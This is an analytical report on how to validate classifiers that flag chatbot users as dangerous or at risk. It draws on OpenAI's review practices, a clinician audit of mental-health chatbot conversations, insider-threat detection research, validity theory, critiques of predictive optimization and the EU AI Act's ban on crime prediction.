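Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. If that is right, the threshold in practice depends partly on workload, because a case that needs a careful reading may have to wait in a busy week. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts a time when OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material,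 but not yet for signs of psychological distress. Few reports of a danger in a given year may therefore mean only that nobody was looking for it.

### Age prediction

OpenAI also estimates whether each user is under 18, using signals such as behaviour, and moves those it thinks are minors to a more restricted version of ChatGPT. Adults placed there by mistake can prove their age through Persona, a verification company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*).

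It is much easier to assess whether a user is under 18 than whether a user is dangerous. Being under 18 has one meaning, the status changes on a known date, and an official document can settle nearly every case. Acting on an age estimate also doesn't change the person's age, whereas a police visit to someone judged dangerous may change what they do next.

Even so, OpenAI can't calculate its full error rate from the documents it receives through Persona. Suppose the system moves a million users to the teen version and 50,000 of them prove they are adults. At least 5% of those placements were wrong, but other adults may not have objected. And a 15-year-old whom the system classifies as an adult has no reason to submit proof of age. To measure both kinds of error, OpenAI would have to check the ages of a random sample of users across both versions. Bot Mutiny found no figures for wrong placements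 in the October post.

OpenAI has started to use age where it might otherwise have had to judge intent. It plans to withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers even if their chats show no sign of violence. Another new limit, on detailed accounts of past mass attacks, applies "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". This inconveniences historians, who will get the same answer as would-be attackers, but OpenAI doesn't have to tell the two apart.

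But the October post also says ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems to be "fixating on violence", and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Fixation is another construct, and a crime writer could easily show the outward signs of it. A mistake here would end a conversation or temporarily pause an account, which is much less serious than an arrest.

### An audit of 20,000 mental-health conversations

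An audit of a mental-health chatbot comes closer to measuring what a risk system misses. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, made by Slingshot AI, to find out how often a user mentioned suicide or self-injury without being given a crisis line or similar help. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot.

The chatbot Ash has two layers of protection, a safety classifier and the chatbot's own training. The researchers ran a separate language model over each conversation four times to look for signs of risk, and it flagged 800 conversations. The safety classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed that the classifier had missed signs of risk in 80. In 77 of those, the chatbot had offered crisis resources anyway. The remaining three involved self-injury.

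Two clinicians agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, or 97%. If each of them marked about as many conversations as the final count, their kappa was about 0.91, compared with 0.55 for the annotators of harmful prompts described earlier. The clinicians' expertise must have helped, but their question was also easier, because they were judging whether a conversation contained signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury and didn't have to predict whether the person would act on them.

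Reviewing only the flagged conversations would overlook anything the language model had missed, so the researchers also drew 600 at random from the 20,000. Clinicians read these without knowing how the automated systems had classified them. They found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and the chatbot had offered help in all six.

Finding no misses in 600 conversations doesn't mean that there are none in the other 19,400. The "rule of three" gives an upper limit. If the true rate of misses is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

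*p* = 3 / *n*.

For 600 conversations, the limit is 3/600, or 0.5%. If the true miss rate were higher, a sample of this size would have no misses less than one time in 20.

The 0.5% is less reassuring than it sounds because it is a share of all conversations, and only 1% of the sample involved suicide or self-injury. If the chatbot failed in 0.5% of all conversations, it could be failing half the people who needed help. Six successes out of six can't rule out a failure rate nearly that high. The language model that did the flagging also caught all six, but the reported 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate runs from 54% to 100%.

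This method would be much less useful to a chatbot company looking for planned attacks. Suppose, as before, that one user in a million is planning an attack. To bring the upper limit down to one miss per million users, the company would have to examine three million randomly chosen accounts and find no missed planner among them. Even then, it couldn't rule out that it was missing every planner. Its reviewers would also need some way to recognise a planner, whereas the clinicians could usually find what they were looking for in the text.

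But a safety classifier can miss risk that a user expresses in code. One Ash user had made up a code in which shapes stood for things like suicidal thoughts and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later mentioned only the shapes and colours, the classifier didn't respond. This user had explained the code to the chatbot, but someone planning an attack would have good reason to keep theirs secret.

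In the random sample, the language model flagged 11 conversations, and five were false alarms. That is good enough for a system used to choose what clinicians read next.

### Employees as insider threats

Employers use similar methods to look for staff who steal data or sabotage computers. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) tested one such system in August. It reads records of logins, files, emails, web visits and devices. One language model turns each run of ten events into a set of 17 risk indicators, and a second uses a sequence of these sets to decide whether the activity is malicious. The best version's F1 score was 11.4 percentage points higher than that of the previous best system built on language models.

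The labels come from CERT r5.2, a synthetic dataset covering 2,000 employees, of whom 99 are malicious. An event counts as malicious if the dataset's designers made it part of an attack. As with the conversations that GPT-5.4 wrote to order, the correct labels are known with certainty, but they describe scripted behavior. A run of ten events counts as malicious if any one of them is, and because the runs overlap, one malicious event can produce ten malicious runs containing mostly ordinary work.

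More importantly, every run in the test came from the 99 malicious employees. The "benign" examples are the same people's activity around the time of their attacks. This keeps the system from scoring well by learning that attackers tend to hold certain jobs. The test measures how well the system finds the suspicious part of a known attacker's records. But because it leaves out the other 1,901 employees, it can't measure how often the system would accuse an innocent person.

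The system would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. The 99 employees produced about 34,000 runs each. If innocent employees produce as many, and the system wrongly flags one run in 1,000, it will flag each of them about 34 times, though some of these flags would belong to the same incident because runs overlap. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their precision figures reflect the share of malicious runs in their sample, which was 46%, and not the share in the full records.

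### Acting on uncertain signs

A company doesn't need to be sure that a user will attack before it tells someone. A referral can be a request to find out more, because the police can check things that no reviewer can see, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened the same person before. It would also be hard to defend ignoring a specific threat against a named woman on the grounds that most people who make such threats never carry them out.

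How certain a company should be before referring a user to the police depends on how much harm a visit to a harmless person would do and how much harm an attack would do. Suppose a visit to a harmless person does a thousandth as much harm as an attack, and a visit to someone planning an attack prevents it one time in four. A visit then does more good than harm on average if the chance that the user is planning an attack is above about one in 250. At the hypothetical company, about one in 1,100 automated flags involves a planner, which is below that threshold. Among the cases its reviewers confirmed, one in 13 does, which is well above it. But the "thousandth" is a value judgement, and police would still visit 12 people who had planned nothing for every one who was planning an attack.

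Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that American law allows a provider to disclose messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require it to. The European Union requires large platforms to promptly tell the authorities about content suggesting a serious threat to life or safety. Van Dort wants American companies to report serious threats to a central tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. This would take the decision away from people with a commercial interest in it. But the experts would be reading the same messages, so they might be no better than the companies at telling a plan from a fantasy.

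The strongest objection is the harm a false accusation can do. Van Dort notes that the arrival of police can startle people and lead to serious harm. A company also can't control what the authorities do with its report, as the Brazilian farmer's 54 days in custody show, whether or not the suspicion about him was right. An account may not even belong to the person it seems to, so a system that inferred intent perfectly could still send police to the wrong address. Futurism raised the possibility of "swatting", in which somebody poses as another person and makes violent threats so that armed police will go to the victim's home.

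Everyone loses privacy, since the company has to scan millions of harmless conversations to find a few threats. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend, and some will stop if they think a stranger may read what they write. They could include angry or frightened people whom a calm reply might have helped, and people planning violence, who would then leave less evidence for a classifier to find.

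## Combining the evidence: deciding whether to keep, redefine or abandon a target

An audit that uses several of these methods will usually produce mixed results. The chatbot company might find that its contractors agree well, that its score jumps when users swear, and that nobody knows what flagged users did next. Averaging these results into one grade would be a mistake, because good agreement between contractors can't make up for the missing follow-up data.

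### Kane's argument-based approach

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as checking an argument. Anyone who wants to use a score first writes down each inference between the raw responses and the final action, along with the assumptions it needs, and then checks whether the evidence supports them. There are typically four inferences:

- scoring, from what a person did to a score
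- generalization, from that score to how the person would score on similar tasks
- extrapolation, from the test to behaviour outside it
- the decision rule, from expected behaviour to an action

More ambitious claims need more support, and a company that calls the police needs all four inferences to hold.

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt this approach to machine learning. They argue that accuracy on held-out data supports generalization if those data played no part in training, come from the same population as future cases and are numerous enough. Any further conclusion needs its own assumptions and evidence. When the evidence doesn't support a conclusion, they advise narrowing it and testing the narrower version.

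One failed inference can invalidate the whole argument, so the company should start by testing the weakest, while allowing for how long each test takes. Suppose a label audit takes 5 days and has a 40% chance of ending the project, while a follow-up study takes 365 days and has an 80% chance. Starting with the audit takes 224 days on average (5 + 0.6 × 365), and starting with the follow-up takes 366 (365 + 0.2 × 5). The company should therefore run the audit first, even though the follow-up tests a more doubtful inference.

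For the violence classifier, the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would defeat it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely to commit violence" names one thing | Policy staff define the harm, victim and period, then classify test cases separately | They classify the cases differently | Split the target or drop it |
| Contractors' marks record it | Kappa, raters from varied backgrounds, comparison with later assaults | Low kappa, or marks that follow dialect | Get new labels |
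| The score is stable and holds for all users | Repeated training runs, held-out data from the whole user population | Different runs flag different people | Take no action against individuals |
| The model responds to signs of violence | Matched edits, a meaningless target that keeps the suspected shortcut | Swearing moves the score more than a stated plan does | Change the data or training |
| The score is distinct from distress | Multitrait-multimethod matrix | It tracks distress better than violence | Rename the score or drop it |
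| High scorers are more likely to attack someone | Follow-up of flagged and unflagged users, without selective labels | Both groups attack at the same rate | Stop making forecasts |
| Telling the police does more good than harm | Positive predictive value after review, records of what police visits achieved | Mistaken visits do more harm than the others prevent | Use the score only to choose what reviewers read |

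The company should probably begin with the definition, which its staff can test in a few afternoons. Because of selective labels, it may never get good evidence on whether high scorers attack people. The lack of evidence wouldn't refute the claim that they do, but the company couldn't treat that claim as established.

People can also conclude too much when a claim fails. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers competed to predict how young people's lives would turn out. Every model did poorly, and some researchers asked whether such outcomes are unpredictable in principle. To conclude that, they would have to rule out other explanations, such as too small a sample or missing information. Similarly, a failed follow-up would be a good reason to stop using this classifier, but it wouldn't prove that nobody can predict violence from chats.

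Test specialists disagree about whether the effects of police visits belong under validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. Shepard (2016) replies that people always design a test for some purpose, so validation should cover that purpose, and adds that Kane's approach keeps the work manageable by identifying the most critical claims, including those about consequences. The company needs both kinds of evidence whatever it calls them. But Cizek's distinction helps when something goes wrong, because better labels won't fix a problem that lies only in the police visits.

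### From a dangerous user to a stated plan

Suppose the company's staff can't agree on a definition of "likely to commit violence". The company could redefine the target instead of abandoning it, replacing "this user is dangerous" with "this conversation contains a stated plan to harm a named person", a version of the expressed-intent target suggested earlier.

Reviewers can check this target without waiting a year, and suspending an account no longer spoils the evidence, because it doesn't change what the owner wrote. An appeal can also address something definite, since a novelist can show that the named victim is a character in her book, whereas hardly anybody can prove that they aren't dangerous.

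The new target also leaves out many people who are planning attacks. Suppose 100 users are planning attacks, 60 of them mention violence to the chatbot, and only 25 state a plan and name the victim. Even a perfect detector of the new target would miss the other 75, including people who plan to attack a crowd and have no particular victim in mind. The company could expand the target to include plans against a named place, which reviewers can check just as easily.

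After redefining a target, a company still relies on the old construct if its actions assume it. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 flagged conversations from different users and find that 1,800 state a plan, so 90% of the flags are correct. If one in 50 of those 1,800 users would carry out the plan, and none of the other 200 would attack anyone, only 36 of the 2,000 are future attackers, or 1.8%. The 90% is the right figure if the company refuses to help with the plan or enforces a published rule against threats. But the company would ask the police to visit a user because that user may attack someone, so the relevant figure for that decision is 1.8%. The share of future attackers is also the relevant figure for OpenAI's threshold of a credible and imminent risk.

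A visit might still be justified at 1.8%, which is well above the rough threshold of one in 250 (0.4%) worked out earlier. But the company would have to defend the visit by comparing those two figures, not by citing the classifier's 90% accuracy.

Labeling accounts that have several flags as "high-risk users" would also bring back the old construct. When the company contacts the police, it should send the user's words, with their date and context, instead of a label.

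### The questions that Coston and colleagues propose

Coston and colleagues have drafted questions for organisations deciding whether to build a predictive algorithm at all. They think ordinary ethics checklists encourage people to assume a system will be released and ask only whether they have completed every step.

Their main example is a child-protection hotline, whose staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The staff first say what they would ask an oracle that knew the future, perhaps whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. They then compare this with the outcomes in their records. One outcome is another call to the hotline. The records cover this for every family, but people sometimes call when nothing is wrong, and at the same level of risk they call more often about poor families and families of colour. Another outcome is the child's removal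 from home, which the records cover only for families the agency investigated.

Selective labels are a problem here too. If an investigation leads to help and the children then do well, a model trained on the records could wrongly learn that families like theirs don't need investigating.

Staff also have to give evidence that each of the model's inputs is a plausible risk factor or protective factor, though it needn't cause the outcome directly. They then have to say how future cases may differ from past ones. In the example, the state widened its reporting rules in 2019 to include teachers and sports coaches, so the hotline began to receive calls that nobody would have made before. Finally, staff say what they expect an algorithm to add, such as summaries of records that call workers have no time to read.

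Coston and colleagues wrote the example answers themselves and had not yet studied how organisations would use the questions. They also say that good answers alone wouldn't justify an algorithm.

The chatbot company might ask the oracle, "Will this user attack somebody in the next twelve months if we do nothing?" Even with a correct answer, the company wouldn't know what to do, because a police visit could prevent the attack, have no effect or provoke it. A more useful question would be what would happen under each action the company could take.

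### The case against predictive optimization

This gap between predicting and deciding is the first of seven objections that Wang, Kapoor and colleagues raise to "predictive optimization" in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). The term means machine learning that predicts individuals' futures in order to make decisions about them. They found 47 examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight of the most consequential, including COMPAS and systems used in hiring, lending and child protection.

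A school might correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring won't help if the reason is that the student's family is moving to another city. Predicting which defendants will miss a court date doesn't reveal that a simple reminder makes people more likely to turn up. Wang and colleagues also object that:

- the label often differs from the construct
- the people in the training data differ from those whom the system judges
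- social outcomes are hard to predict accurately by any method
- error rates differ between groups in ways that technical changes can't fix
- a meaningful right to appeal uses up much of the promised saving
- people change their behaviour to get better scores

A tool can do serious harm when the population it is used on differs from the one it was built with. One pretrial detention tool was built with data on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in those data, and the tool's thresholds led courts to detain too many people.

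Among the eight systems, Facebook's suicide prediction most resembles a user-risk classifier. Wang and colleagues give its construct as suicide risk and its label as whether someone had judged the person to be at high risk. Facebook used the prediction to decide whether to refer people for a welfare check. Most of Wang and colleagues' objections also apply to a classifier trained on contractors' marks, because the marks are guesses about the future and the company acts on them as forecasts. Strictly, though, their category excludes such a classifier because it copies past human judgements.

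Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show why theirs is an exception. They support this with a table of 56 judgements, one for each objection to each of the eight systems. They report at least some evidence for every judgement, but for 34 of them it is only partial or circumstantial, which they attribute to secretive developers and a lack of research. They also deliberately chose consequential systems, so the table can't show how common these flaws are elsewhere. Their case for putting the burden of proof on developers is stronger, because a developer can run the necessary tests, which the people its system assesses usually can't do.

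They require more justification when a decision is severe, imposes a burden or leaves people no alternative. A police referral therefore needs a lot, while a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday needs little to send an advertisement. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harms.

One alternative they suggest is to use categories the public can understand. When Covid vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave priority to groups such as health workers and older people instead of calculating each person's risk of death. People could tell when their turn would come and could argue about the order. A rule that reviewers will read any conversation in which someone states a plan to harm a named person has some of the same advantages.

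### When a useful prediction needs no theory

Many developers would answer that a prediction can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. Wang and colleagues discuss a well-known version of this defence, in which the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others argued that many policy problems are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Someone making that decision needs only a forecast, because the umbrella has no effect on the rain.

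Kleinberg's group used hip and knee replacement as their main example. Some patients die within a year of the operation, too soon to benefit much. The group calculated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died within the year. Wang and colleagues object that this mistakenly denies surgery to nearly four people for each futile operation it avoids. They add that a patient's risk of dying doesn't show how much the patient would benefit from surgery or what risks the patient would choose to take.

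Wang and colleagues say that choosing the best action required causal knowledge in every real problem they considered. Requiring the best action seems too strict, because a company may only need to do better than it does now. Coston and all four of these critics have since contributed to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which shifts attention from how well systems predict to what happens when people use them.

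A prediction needs a theory to explain it when it will be used to change how people are treated. In one medical example, a model learned that hospital patients with asthma were less likely than others to be readmitted. This was true because doctors put more of them in intensive care, where they got better treatment. The model could forecast what would happen under existing practice without a theory of why. But a hospital that used it to give asthma patients less care would have removed the reason they did well.

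The defence works fairly well if the company uses its score only to decide which conversations reviewers read first. Reading a conversation doesn't change its contents, a mistake wastes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and the company can measure the benefit. It could give reviewers 1,000 conversations from the top of the queue and 1,000 chosen at random from the same week. If they find 60 stated plans in the first group and one in the second, the queue is useful even if the model relies on a shortcut. The company would need to repeat the comparison regularly, because users' language changes and a shortcut can stop working without warning.

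The same defence fails for police referrals, because a visit can change what the user does and a mistake can do serious harm. Officers also can't tell what to look for from a score that nobody can explain.

### What European law bans

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits and characteristics, according to the law firm Wiggin. Profiling means evaluating people by automated processing of their personal data. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of police predicting crime using only people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

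The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban's scope depends heavily on the word "solely". The ban doesn't apply when a system supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime and that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. Adding a token input doesn't avoid the ban, because any other element has to be real, substantial and meaningful. The ban also doesn't cover location-based forecasts that don't profile individuals, predictions of administrative offences, or most assessments of companies. A system that is exempt because it supports a human assessment still counts as high-risk, so it must meet requirements such as human oversight.

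The ban mainly concerns police forces and those who act for them. It can cover a private company if the law gives the company public powers, if the police ask it to predict whether someone will offend, or if it has to make such predictions to meet a legal duty, as banks do for money laundering. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot company that scores users on its own initiative. If the police began asking for scores on particular people, the company would probably find it easier to defend a written plan to harm a named person as a verifiable fact than a "dangerous" personality.

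The EU AI Act's ban on crime prediction took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities could enforce it from 2 August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that nobody had announced any enforcement. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) notes that the European Commission's guidelines of 4 February 2025 are not binding. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted changes to the Act called the Digital Omnibus. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls these changes more cosmetic than real and says they mostly bought time. The ban survived, and the Commission's *AI Act* page lists it among nine prohibited practices, the newest of which took effect in December 2026.

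A legal ban doesn't show that the predictions are invalid. It exists because authorities should judge people on what they have actually done, a reason that applies to accurate predictions too. Young men commit more assaults than old women, so a forecast from age and sex alone would do better than chance, but European police still couldn't base an individual's risk assessment on those two facts alone.

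The Dutch probation service used OxRec, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, about 44,000 times a year. Investigators found that it misjudged this risk in a quarter of cases, which is evidence against its validity. They also found that it broke privacy law, which more accurate predictions would not have fixed. The ministry told the service to change the tool or stop using it.

An exemption from the ban doesn't make a prediction valid either. The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for national security, so an intelligence service could lawfully use a personality score that the Act bars the police from using, but the score would predict crime no better.
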